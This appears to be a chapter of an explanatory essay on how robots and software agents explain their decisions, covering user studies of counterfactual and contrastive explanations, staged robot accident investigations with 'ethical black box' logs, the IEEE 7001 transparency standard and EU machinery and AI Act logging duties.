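A faithful answer can be checked, but the person who asked may still learn nothing from it. Concept explanations helped people predict the self-driving car's behaviour, but two further experiments had more mixed results. Both tested people on answers that a program had derived from the system's own decision process, and in both, more explanation sometimes led to worse results than less.

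### A robot that greeted passers-by

A year before their work on behaviour trees, Love, Andriella and Alenyà (2024), in *What Would I Do If...?*, left a robot unsupervised in the entrance hall of a university building for eight hours a day over four days. Its task was to get people to talk to it. If its camera found nobody, it did nothing. Otherwise it gave each person a score:

score = detection confidence × engagement

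Detection confidence was the software's estimate of how likely it was to have located the person's body. Engagement depended on how near the person was and whether they and the robot were looking at each other. If the highest score passed a threshold, the robot turned to that person with a happy expression, waved and said something like "Hi". If no score passed it, the robot looked straight ahead and greeted nobody in particular.

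To explain a greeting, a program ran a simpler version of the memory exercise's search, looking for a threshold in a single variable beyond which the robot would have acted differently. If several variables qualified, the program picked one at random. People who came up to the robot could take a short test on its tablet, and 115 did. The researchers left out 23 who had interacted with the robot before and assigned the other 92 at random to three groups:

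- The control group read only what the robot had done, such as "I tried to get Person A to talk to me."
- The explanation group also read a reason, such as that Person A was looking at the robot.
- The counterfactual group read the reason and what the robot would have done otherwise, such as trying Person B if Person A had not been looking.

Each participant saw a photograph of the moment the robot made its decision. They then imagined another person, Bob, was there and said what the robot would do if something about Bob were different, such as where he was looking. They chose from three possible decisions and "I don't know". A correct answer scored 1, a wrong one −1 and "I don't know" 0.

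| Group | People | Average score | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 30 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| Explanation | 31 | 0.23 | 0.89 |
| Explanation and counterfactual | 31 | 0.03 | 0.91 |

In the researchers' statistical analysis, the explanation group did significantly better than each of the others, and the counterfactual group did no better than the control group. The extra sentence seemed to cancel the benefit of the explanation.

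The group averages support this result less than the published analysis suggests. Scores varied so much within each group that chance would produce gaps this large more than a third of the time in a simple comparison of averages. In that comparison, the version people read accounts for about 1% of the variation in scores. The published analysis reports 7%, and the article does not explain the difference. A larger experiment would be needed to establish whether counterfactuals do any harm.

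Even the control group did better than blind guessing among the three decisions, which would average −0.33, so people evidently had some idea of how a greeting robot behaves. They did best on questions about distance, with an average of 0.37, and scored slightly below zero on those about gaze, engagement and detection confidence. Love and colleagues had expected questions about physical facts to be easier than those about calculated quantities, but people found gaze no easier than engagement, even though gaze is as visible as distance.

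### What the extra sentence may have done

Love and colleagues suggest two reasons why the counterfactual might have hurt. It gave people more to take in, and it may have misled them about the robot's preferences. Someone who hears that the robot would have greeted Person C if C had been more engaged might conclude that it preferred C and settled for A, when it actually greeted whoever had the highest score. The experiment did not measure confusion or mental effort, so it cannot show whether either suggestion is right.

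The counterfactual may also have been true of the photograph but a poor guide to the test. Suppose Person A scores 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54 and Person B scores 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40, with a threshold of 0.3. If A had looked away and A's engagement had dropped to 0.2, A's score would have been 0.18 and the robot would have greeted B, and this is what the participant reads. In the test, the participant sees Bob added and has to say what the robot would do if Bob were not looking. Bob's score would be low, so the robot would greet A, who is still looking at the robot. A participant who had learned "if someone looks away, the robot tries Person B" would get this wrong.

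To answer reliably, participants needed to know that the robot compares everybody and picks the highest score. No version included this information. The counterfactual described one result of the comparison, and that result depended on who else was in the hall.

The design also can't separate the effect of the counterfactual's content from the effect of its added length, because everyone who read the counterfactual also read the explanation. A fourth group that read only the counterfactual would have helped. The participants also hadn't asked any questions. The foil in each counterfactual was whatever the robot would have done after the program changed the variable it had chosen, and the participant may never have wondered about Person B.

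### Beliefs, desires and intentions

*Contrastive Explanations of BDI Agents* (Winikoff, 2026) starts from the asker's foil instead. BDI, short for belief, desire and intention, is a common way of building software agents. The agent stores beliefs about the world, desires (its goals) and intentions (the plans it has committed to). People explain their own choices in similar terms, so a program can turn these stored items into explanations fairly directly.

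Winikoff represents such an agent as a *goal-plan tree*. Each goal branches into smaller goals or actions. Under some goals the agent must do everything on the branches, and under others it picks one. His example is an agent that wants coffee and can get it in one of three ways:

- **From the kitchen**, if a staff card is available. It gets either its own card or a colleague's, goes to the kitchen and makes the coffee.
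- **From Ann's office**, if Ann is there. It goes to the office, takes a coffee pod and makes the coffee.
- **From a shop**, if it has money. It goes to the shop, pays and collects the coffee.

Ann is out. The agent has money, and both its own card and a colleague's are available. It takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. If someone asks "Why did you take your own card?", the program finds six reasons:

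1. It wanted kitchen coffee.
2. It had its own card.
3. A staff card was available.
4. Ann was not in her office.
5. It preferred its own card to a colleague's.
6. It preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee.

The first is a desire and the next three are beliefs. Winikoff calls the last two *valuings*, which are preferences between options that were both available.

If the question is "Why did you take your own card instead of a colleague's?", the program finds the lowest point in the tree where the paths to the two actions divide, which here is the choice of card. The program then drops the goals and conditions that both actions share, and all the choices the agent made higher up. The agent would have wanted kitchen coffee whichever card it used, so the program drops that reason, along with Ann's absence and the preference for kitchen over shop. This leaves the second and fifth reasons, that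 the agent had its own card and that it preferred to use it.

The filter works less well if the paths divide near the top of the tree. Suppose the question is "Why did you take your own card instead of going to the shop?" Winikoff's published definitions keep all six reasons here. They include Ann's absence because her office was another option at the same choice, although she would have been out whether the agent went to the kitchen or the shop. Her absence fails Lipton's test, as does the preference between the two cards. The preference for kitchen coffee makes the difference, but it comes last of the six.

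If the asker doesn't state the foil, the program combines the reasons for every foil that the tree allows. In this example, that again gives all six.

The valuings may also be wrong, because the program infers them from what the agent did and counts any option that was open but not taken as less preferred. If the agent's software took the first card on a list, "I prefer my own card" would describe a preference the agent never had. Winikoff notes that designers can add the values behind each choice to the tree, which would better support such claims.

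He generated 1,000 random trees and compared full and contrastive explanations for their actions to see how much shorter the answers became. When the full explanation had more than 10 reasons, the typical contrastive one stayed about the same size however long the full one was. The comparison measured the number of reasons, not whether the filter kept the right ones.

### Pancakes and a rescue drone

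Winikoff then tested the answers in an online survey. Participants read three scenarios about a robot making pancakes and three about a drone helping with search and rescue. One group saw full explanations, another saw contrastive ones, and a third saw none. At the end, everyone compared the full and contrastive versions and said which they preferred.

The analysis used 104 of the 161 responses, or about 35 per group. Winikoff removed 30 people who failed attention checks and 27 whose answers to two sets of trust questions disagreed. The second exclusion is a little risky, because trust was one of the outcomes and the explanations could have affected how consistently people answered.

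| What the system did | Reason in the contrastive version | Version people preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Robot took ingredients from the cupboard | All the ingredients were at home | Contrastive |
| Robot mixed them by hand | It had no mixer | Contrastive |
| Robot flipped the pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | Full |
| Drone with a low battery flew towards a charging station | It was not at the charging station | Full |
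| Drone gave supplies to a first responder | It had reached the responder with supplies still to deliver | No clear preference |
| Drone flew towards the depot | It had no supplies and was not at the depot | No clear preference |

Contrastive explanations led to more trust than full ones. On a five-point scale, the median trust rating was 3.5 against 3.0 for the pancake robot and 3.67 against 3.17 for the drone. In the first two pancake scenarios, people who saw contrastive explanations were also more confident that the robot had done the right thing. They rated their understanding higher in only one of the six scenarios, which could easily be chance after so many comparisons.

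Unexpectedly, in two scenarios, the spatula and the charging station, people who saw no explanations were significantly more confident that the system had done what it should than people who read the full explanation. They also reported slightly more trust in both systems, though that difference was not significant. These were also the scenarios where people comparing the versions preferred the full one. An explanation that people prefer in a side-by-side comparison may therefore not give them confidence when they see it alone.

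Lower confidence is a bad result only if the system deserved more confidence. In the charging scenario, the drone had agreed to guide a first responder but was flying away to charge. A reader who was given its reasons and doubted that it should have left might have been thinking more carefully than one who was given no reasons.

### Long answers and wrong foils

The shorter explanation did better in both experiments, which may be why their results seem to disagree. Winikoff's contrastive answers did well and were shorter than the alternative, while the counterfactual statements in the entrance hall did badly and made the answer longer. Winikoff suggests that long or complicated explanations may reduce trust.

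His own data give this only partial support. People who read the full explanations were no more likely than the others to complain about the level of detail. The full explanations also had faults besides length. In the texts printed in the longer version of Winikoff's paper, the drone says it has "a task to guide the first responder" in both scenarios about delivering supplies. The contrastive versions leave this out. Readers who noticed the mismatch had a good reason to trust the drone less, and the survey measured trust in it just after the last of these scenarios. The mismatch can't explain the results for the pancake robot, though.

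Some of the preferences probably arose because the program guessed the wrong foil. For the flipped pancake, the program's foil was tossing it in the air, so "because I have a spatula" was a correct answer. Winikoff points out that readers may never have thought of tossing it. Someone who wondered why the robot flipped the pancake at that moment needed to hear that the first side was ready, but the filter had removed that reason.

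The charging scenario looks like a clearer case. The obvious question is why the drone went to charge instead of guiding the responder, and the answer is that its battery was low. The program instead explained that the drone flew towards the station "instead of charging the battery" because it was not there yet. This explanation is true and follows from the tree, but it leaves out the low battery. The preference for the full version was stronger here than in any other scenario.

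Winikoff recommends letting the user state the foil, but this may have a drawback, judging by an experiment with 628 people and an AI adviser that recommended exercises. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) predicted the foil with a model of the average person's choice. People who saw this predicted choice contrasted with the AI's improved more at the task than people who saw only the AI's reasons. A random foil was less effective than the predicted one, though the difference was only marginally significant. Having people choose first and using their choice as the foil did not improve learning further, and it left them feeling less competent and less in control.

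A predicted foil can therefore be good enough, at least for advice on a familiar subject. A robot has the added problem that people may be surprised by different things, such as which tool it used or when it acted.

### What readers already knew

Explanations had little chance to help in the survey, because each scenario described the situation before the system acted. For example, readers learned that the robot had no mixer, then that it mixed by hand, and then that it did so because it had no mixer. Winikoff mentions an earlier study by Kaptein and colleagues in which explanations made people less likely to follow a system's advice. Kaptein and colleagues speculated that people were put off by being told what they already knew.

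Someone standing next to a real robot gets no such summary. They may not know that its battery is low, and they may have to step out of its way. Guebara would have learned something from "this button calls Knightscope", but the survey's readers had no problem to solve and had not asked for anything.

The entrance hall was more realistic, but people there answered questions about an imaginary Bob from a photograph. Each person saw only one explanation and could not ask another question. Love and colleagues (2026) propose a study in which people question a robot over a longer session. They also report on a systematic review they took part in, which found no standard way to measure people's understanding of robots. Their own evaluation was the only one the review found outside controlled settings.

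### Preference, trust and prediction

The experiments also measured different things. Love and colleagues tested prediction and did not ask whether people liked the explanation or trusted the robot. Winikoff asked about preference, understanding and trust (which even empty explanations can raise), but did not ask participants to predict the pancake robot's behaviour, such as what it would do without its spatula.

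There are useful tests of an explanation besides prediction. Winikoff reports that Omeiza and colleagues found that contrastive explanations of a self-driving car did not improve understanding compared with ordinary answers to "why", but did make people better at assigning accountability for a collision or near miss. An explanation may therefore help an investigator even if it doesn't help a pedestrian predict when the car will stop.

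Someone may also want to change what a system does. Trapp, Sadeghi and Vogelsang (2025), in *From Facts to Foils*, studied homes and offices where rules control the lights, doors and speakers. In one scene, a room was lit at 70% brightness. The causal explanation was that only one person was in the room. The counterfactual explanation was that the lights would be at 100% if a device were connected to the projector, so someone who wanted more light could try connecting one.

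Seventeen people ranked causal and counterfactual explanations in six scenes, and neither kind was a clear favourite. On a five-point scale, they rated the wording of causal explanations much higher (4.24 against 2.94) and the content of counterfactual ones slightly higher (3.65 against 3.53). They tended to prefer causal explanations under time pressure and counterfactual ones when they wanted to change something. This fits the idea that counterfactuals take more effort to process, but the scenes where causal explanations did best also came first, when people had the least practice. The participants were personal contacts of the researchers, and nobody tested whether they could predict what the rules would do.

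### True but no use

Trapp and colleagues try to make counterfactuals useful by discarding changes that the user cannot make. In their worked example, Alice enters her living room in the evening, wants it dark and finds the lamp on. She can't change the time or the sun, so the explanation she gets is that the lamp would have been off if the room had been empty. Alice could leave, but then she would not be in the dark room she wanted.

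The reply also appears to be false. The example ranks four rules but doesn't make clear which end of the ranking has priority. Either way, one of the two rules that turn the lamp on, after 5 p.m. or after sunset, outranks the rule that turns it off in an empty room, so the lamp would have stayed on. Rerunning the rules with the room empty would have revealed the mistake, so answers filtered for usefulness still need to be checked for truth.

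Davies and Esfandiari (2026), in *Ex-Plan*, put more weight on that check. Their method explains a BDI agent's behaviour from a log of its beliefs and actions. In one example, a household robot orders beer online, and its owner asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The program compares the conditions of the plan that led to the order with those of a plan that would have fetched a beer. The second plan required beer to be in the fridge. The program then searches back through the log for the last event that made this condition false, which was the robot's discovery that the fridge had no beer.

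Winikoff's filter would give the same reason without the event. The event helps someone checking the answer, because they can look it up, though the owner may not care when the robot noticed. The method also doesn't have to guess the foil, because the asker must supply it. Davies and Esfandiari acknowledge that if both plans had been possible, the log would also have to record why the agent chose one over the other. They tested the method on three simulated scenarios but did not test its answers on people.

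In one of those scenarios, a car that normally turns right at a junction turns left, and the passenger asks why it did not turn right. Turning right required the belief that right was the chosen route, and the program finds the moment when the car dropped that belief. The answer "I turned left because right was no longer my chosen route" is short, contrastive and faithful to the log, but the passenger learns almost nothing from it. The useful answer is one step earlier in the log, where the car received a report of heavy traffic to the right.

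## A staged accident and the robot's log

A passenger who hears "right was no longer my chosen route" can't check that answer, but an investigator could check it against the car's log if the log held the needed information. Researchers had paid little attention to investigating robot accidents until a British project called RoboTIPS began staging them, with volunteers as victims, witnesses and investigators.

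The project staged an accident in its April 2022 pilot, described in *A Draft Open Standard for an Ethical Black Box* (Winfield, 2022). In the scenario, a neighbour finds a man called Ross injured on his kitchen floor, while the robot that helps him live independently wanders aimlessly. The robot is supposed to call for help if Ross stops moving, but it seems not to have done so. Two investigators who did not know the scenario inspected the robot and the room, read the robot's log, and interviewed Ross and four others. They correctly deduced the robot's role in the accident, although some of the testimony was unreliable. Winfield withheld the details because he planned to stage the same accident again.

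Ross could ask the robot much the same question as Guebara: why did you not call for help? Several answers would fit what the neighbour saw. For example, the robot might not have registered that Ross had stopped moving, it might have tried to call without a WiFi connection, or somebody might have switched the function off.

### The man in the exoskeleton

Winfield, Webb and colleagues staged an accident in February 2024 and give a full account of it in *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (2024). Paul is lifting containers onto high shelves in a warehouse, wearing a powered exoskeleton that helps him bend his arms. His supervisor, Mike, argues with him, and in the ensuing scuffle Mike falls and hurts his back. Mike says Paul used the exoskeleton's strength to push him, which Paul denies.

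Mike goes home. Paul's manager urges him to take a break, but Paul returns to work without waiting for a replacement supervisor. A box then falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious. Paul later says that the exoskeleton stopped responding and kept him from protecting his face. His manager thinks Paul was upset and made a wrong movement.

Only the volunteer playing Paul knew the whole scenario in advance. The others knew their own roles and improvised their lines. The two investigators arrived after the accident, knowing only what type of robot was involved. They inspected the scene and the exoskeleton and interviewed everyone, including a manufacturer's representative played by one of the researchers. Then they examined the log.

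The log was designed to store 12 values every second, six for each arm: the readings from two muscle sensors, the signal that activated the elbow motor, and the elbow's position, torque and temperature. A fault on the day kept the muscle readings out of the log.

The investigators could not establish whether Paul had pushed Mike. The log showed no movement of the exoskeleton's arms during the scuffle, which supported Paul, but they had little confidence in this evidence without the muscle readings. Even a complete log might not have been enough, because a push can take less than a second and Paul could have used his shoulder without bending his elbows. The muscle readings might have shown that his arms were tense, but most people's arms would be tense in a scuffle.

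The investigators were much more confident about the second accident. Every value in the log dropped to zero when Paul fell, which they took as evidence that the exoskeleton had lost power. They were right, as the researchers had disconnected the power as planned, at a safe moment. However, the investigators and researchers later recognised that a faulty logger could also have produced the zeros, so they suggested adding a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working.

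The exoskeleton had lost power, so it could not have answered if Paul had asked why it did not let him raise his hands. Its log survived because the exoskeleton sent its data to a laptop. The log recorded the power failure but not its cause.

The investigators made four recommendations:

- Co-workers should keep a minimum distance from anyone wearing the exoskeleton.
- Workers should have to obey a senior manager's instruction to stop or to wait for a supervisor.
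- The exoskeleton should have a fail-safe so that it cannot freeze under load if the power fails.
- An alarm should warn the wearer if the muscle sensors fail.

They also had trouble understanding the muscle and control data. Neither was an expert on exoskeletons, and they wanted a tool that could plot the data or play it back.

### What the black box records

Winfield and his colleague Marina Jirotka call such a logger an *ethical black box*, after the flight recorders in aircraft. Winfield, van Maris and colleagues (2022), in *An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots*, propose a draft open standard for it. The box holds one record about the robot, including its maker and the person responsible for it, and one about the log itself. The remaining records describe the robot's operation and can include:

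- the movements that the software ordered from each motor, and those that the motor made;
- the battery level and the readings from touch, distance, motion and temperature sensors;
- camera images and sound clips;
- commands from people and the robot's replies;
- a code for the robot's decision about what to do next, with a reason;
- the state of the WiFi connection.

The draft suggests recording data from the motors and short-range sensors every two seconds and camera images every ten. Commands and replies go into the log as they occur. When the storage is full, new records overwrite the oldest.

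Nearly all these fields are optional, including the decision and the reason for it, so a log containing little more than times could comply with the draft. An earlier proposal, *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems (2017)*, treated the internal states of a robot's ethical reasoning as crucial because investigators would need them to find out why the robot had made a wrong decision.

Data may flow only from the robot to the box, so that logging cannot affect what the robot does. Winfield and colleagues also want the box to help robots answer "Why did you just do that?", but they acknowledge that a robot reading its own box would break this rule. The robot could keep a second copy of the data for that purpose.

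### Why did you not stop?

The draft gives an example record for a small wheeled robot. Its main contents are:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Time | 20 April 2022, 16:40:20 |
| Battery level | 255 |
| Left wheel angle | −175.54 |
| Right wheel angle | 102.09 |
| Infrared sensor 6 | 0.23 |
| Infrared sensor 7 | 0.15 |
| Each of the other six infrared sensors | 0.05 |
| Decision | Code 0020, "obstacle detected" |

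According to a note in the log, the robot was turning left to avoid an obstacle on its right. From the wheel angles alone, an investigator could have seen that the robot turned but not why. With the note, the investigator can also answer the question "why did you turn left instead of going straight on?"

The record does not explain why the robot turned left instead of stopping. An obstacle is a reason to stop as well as a reason to turn, so mentioning it fails Lipton's test. Suppose the software turns the robot away from anything that gives a reading above 0.20, and stops it if a reading exceeds 0.60. The robot then turned instead of stopping because the highest reading was only 0.23. An investigator could test this by running the software again with a reading of 0.70 and checking that the robot stops. But the record doesn't contain the 0.60 limit, so nobody could work out this explanation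 from the record alone.

To rerun a decision with one input changed, an investigator needs:

- **The inputs the software used**, saved at the moment of the decision. At walking pace a robot covers nearly three metres in two seconds, so the reading that made it turn could fall between two records.
- **What the robot had stored from earlier**, such as its goal, its map or the number of times it had tried something.
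- **The exact version of the software**, with its settings and any learned weights.
- **Anything else that could change the result**, such as the random numbers it drew or the time it had for planning.
- **Any later command that overrode the decision**, such as the emergency braking that stopped the test car for the cyclist.

The memory-exercise robot's record of past states supplied much of this, so the search could replay the robot's decisions. Storing the options the robot considered and their scores also helps, because an investigator can then answer some questions without rerunning anything.

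A logged reason may not be the real one, because a careless programmer could make the software write "obstacle detected" every time it logs a decision. An investigator can check the reason by rerunning the decision without the obstacle reading to see whether the decision changes.

*Robot Accident Investigation (2020)* recommends separate black-box standards for cars, healthcare robots and toys. What a black box records should also depend on how the robot makes decisions, since a healthcare robot with fixed rules needs a much smaller record than one controlled by a neural network.

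### Who can ask a robot why

The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) has published a standard on this subject, IEEE 7001-2021, by Winfield, Watson and colleagues, in *IEEE Standard for Transparency of Autonomous Systems*. It sets out levels of transparency for different groups of people. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021), in *IEEE P7001*, summarise the draft levels for robots as follows, though the published standard may word them differently:

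| Level | For users | For accident investigators |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A manual explaining how the robot will behave | A recording of the robot's surroundings before and during an accident |
| 2 | An interactive version of the manual | A log of sensor readings, commands and motor outputs |
| 3 | A "why did you just do that?" function | A log in a standard format that includes high-level decisions |
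| 4 | A "what would you do if … ?" function | The reasons for those decisions |
| 5 | Not defined | Tools for visualising the log |

The standard does not require every robot to answer these questions. Under the draft, a robot complies if it reaches level 1 for any one of five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. In one worked example, a hospital cleaning robot reaches only level 2 for users because it has few behaviours and can indicate them with lights and sounds.

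Levels 3 and 4 also require these functions only for users. For bystanders, the levels start with the robot identifying itself as a machine, then add warnings and information about the data it collects. Emily Ackerman was not using the delivery robot in the kerb ramp, so even a robot that met level 4 for users would not have had to answer her.

Neither function has to answer "why not B?", but the level 4 function might help. The customer at the top of the ramp could ask the robot what it would do if its battery were at 25%. This works only if the customer already suspects that the battery was the reason.

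The draft requires the information to be honest, meaning neither false nor deceptive. But the levels for different groups are independent, so a robot could answer users' questions without keeping any log. An outsider would then struggle to tell whether its answers were honest. A buyer who wants answers that others can check should ask for level 3 for users and level 4 for investigators. Even then, to rerun a decision, the investigator would need the robot's software, and the draft mentions access to source code only at the higher levels for safety certifiers.

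### What European law requires

Winfield and Jirotka want the law to require a black box in every robot, according to UWE Bristol's *Robots. What could possibly go wrong?* European law will require less, and most of the relevant duties do not apply yet.

The Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) covers most powered machines with moving parts, which should include warehouse robots and pavement delivery robots. Road cars fall under vehicle-approval law, and many household appliances fall under electrical-safety law. According to IBF Solutions, the Regulation replaces an older directive on 20 January 2027, a date that reflects an official correction. Machines placed on the market before then can still be sold under the old rules.

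Annex III of the European Union's Regulation sets the main record-keeping duties. Some apply only to machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying autonomy. This wording is aimed at machine learning, so it probably excludes the shopping robot's fixed rules and an ordinary behaviour tree. It is less clear whether it covers a neural network that stops learning before the machine is sold.

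If a machine does qualify, its control system must record data on safety-related decisions made by software that performs a safety function, and keep the data for a year. A decision to make an emergency stop would count, but a decision to end a memory exercise probably would not. Where relevant, the machine must also tell its operators "what it is going to do and why". This is the closest the Regulation comes to requiring an explanation, but it covers planned actions rather than rejected alternatives, and it does not extend to bystanders.

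The EU's AI Act requires AI systems that it classes as high-risk to log events automatically, and the companies that supply or use them must keep the logs for at least six months. Machinery was originally due to come directly under these rules, but the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) requires the European Commission to write matching requirements into the Machinery Regulation. They will cover high-risk AI that is itself a machine or a safety component of one. AI intended only for convenience or user assistance does not count as a safety component. The Omnibus entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

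The AI Act gives a separate right to an explanation. People harmed by a significant decision made with a high-risk system can ask the organisation using the system to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The right applies to certain listed uses, such as recruitment, policing and sorting emergency calls.

This right would not cover a robot that only carries parcels. It would probably cover a patrol robot that judged which alerts to pass to the police, and someone in Guebara's position could then ask the police for an explanation, though the robot would not have to give one. The robot in Huntington Park made no such judgement, because its button simply rang a stored number.

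| Duty | Which robots | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Keep safety-related decision data for one year | Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy | 20 January 2027 |
| Keep a log of interventions and safety software versions for five years | Machinery generally, where relevant | 20 January 2027 |
| Tell operators what the machine will do and why | Machines with self-evolving behaviour and varying autonomy, where relevant | 20 January 2027 |
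| Log events under the AI Act | Robots whose AI has a listed high-risk use | 2 December 2027 |
| Meet matching AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation | Machines that are high-risk AI or have it as a safety component | By 2 August 2028 |
| Explain a significant decision to the person affected | Robots whose AI has a listed high-risk use, with some exceptions | 2 August 2026, but see below |

The right to an explanation probably has little practical effect until 2 December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed the rules that make a system high-risk, though not the right itself. High-risk systems on the market before their rules apply are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly. But those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, so a police robot could have to meet the rules even if its design stayed the same.

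### Objections to keeping a log

A log detailed enough to explain Ross's accident might include pictures of him lying on the floor. The robot could instead record only what its perception software reported, such as "person on floor, two metres away". This would be enough to rerun the decision about calling for help, but not to check whether the software had interpreted the image correctly. Such a record would have been enough to show that the car had detected the cyclist and that the fault came later. Recording only these reports seems a reasonable compromise for a home robot, provided that people know what it records.

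Camera images take far more storage than the other readings. In the draft standard's examples, an image takes 307,200 bytes, so one image every ten seconds adds up to about 2.7 gigabytes a day, or nearly a terabyte a year. Rerunning a neural driving planner that works directly from images could require images from several cameras many times a second, which would be expensive to store for long. Overwriting old images and preserving them only after an incident would reduce both the storage cost and the privacy risk, but it would not help someone who complained a month later.

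The manufacturer's control over the log is a more serious problem. Winfield and colleagues note that the reasons for decisions are usually inside control software that outsiders cannot access. The draft black-box standard also lets the maker or operator choose what each decision code means. Its checksum, a number calculated from a record's contents, can reveal accidental damage, but anyone who deliberately changed a record could calculate a new one. After the incident in Pittsburgh, Starship itself reviewed its robot's footage and told the public what it showed.

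Companies could publish their decision codes and regularly lodge a digital fingerprint of the log with an independent body, which would expose later changes to the log. The fingerprint would not prove the original entries were true, so investigators would still need to rerun decisions. They would also need access to the records, which the Machinery Regulation requires companies to provide only when a national authority makes a reasoned request, and only to show that the machine meets the rules. An injured person would have to rely on other law, for example by asking a court to order disclosure.

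Logs can also lead investigators to blame the machine rather than people. The exoskeleton's log showed that the power failed, but it contained nothing about the missing supervisor or the manager who let Paul carry on. Half of the investigators' recommendations concerned how people worked, and those came from interviews. The investigators later said they should have read the log before the interviews so they could ask better questions. They also warned that logs can be persuasive and misleading because they record only part of what happened.

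The draft standard offers some protection against this by requiring every log to include the name and contact details of a person responsible for the robot. Recording who set each limit would also help, because somebody decided how close an obstacle had to be before the robot would stop, even though "Obstacle detected" sounds like a fact about the robot's surroundings.
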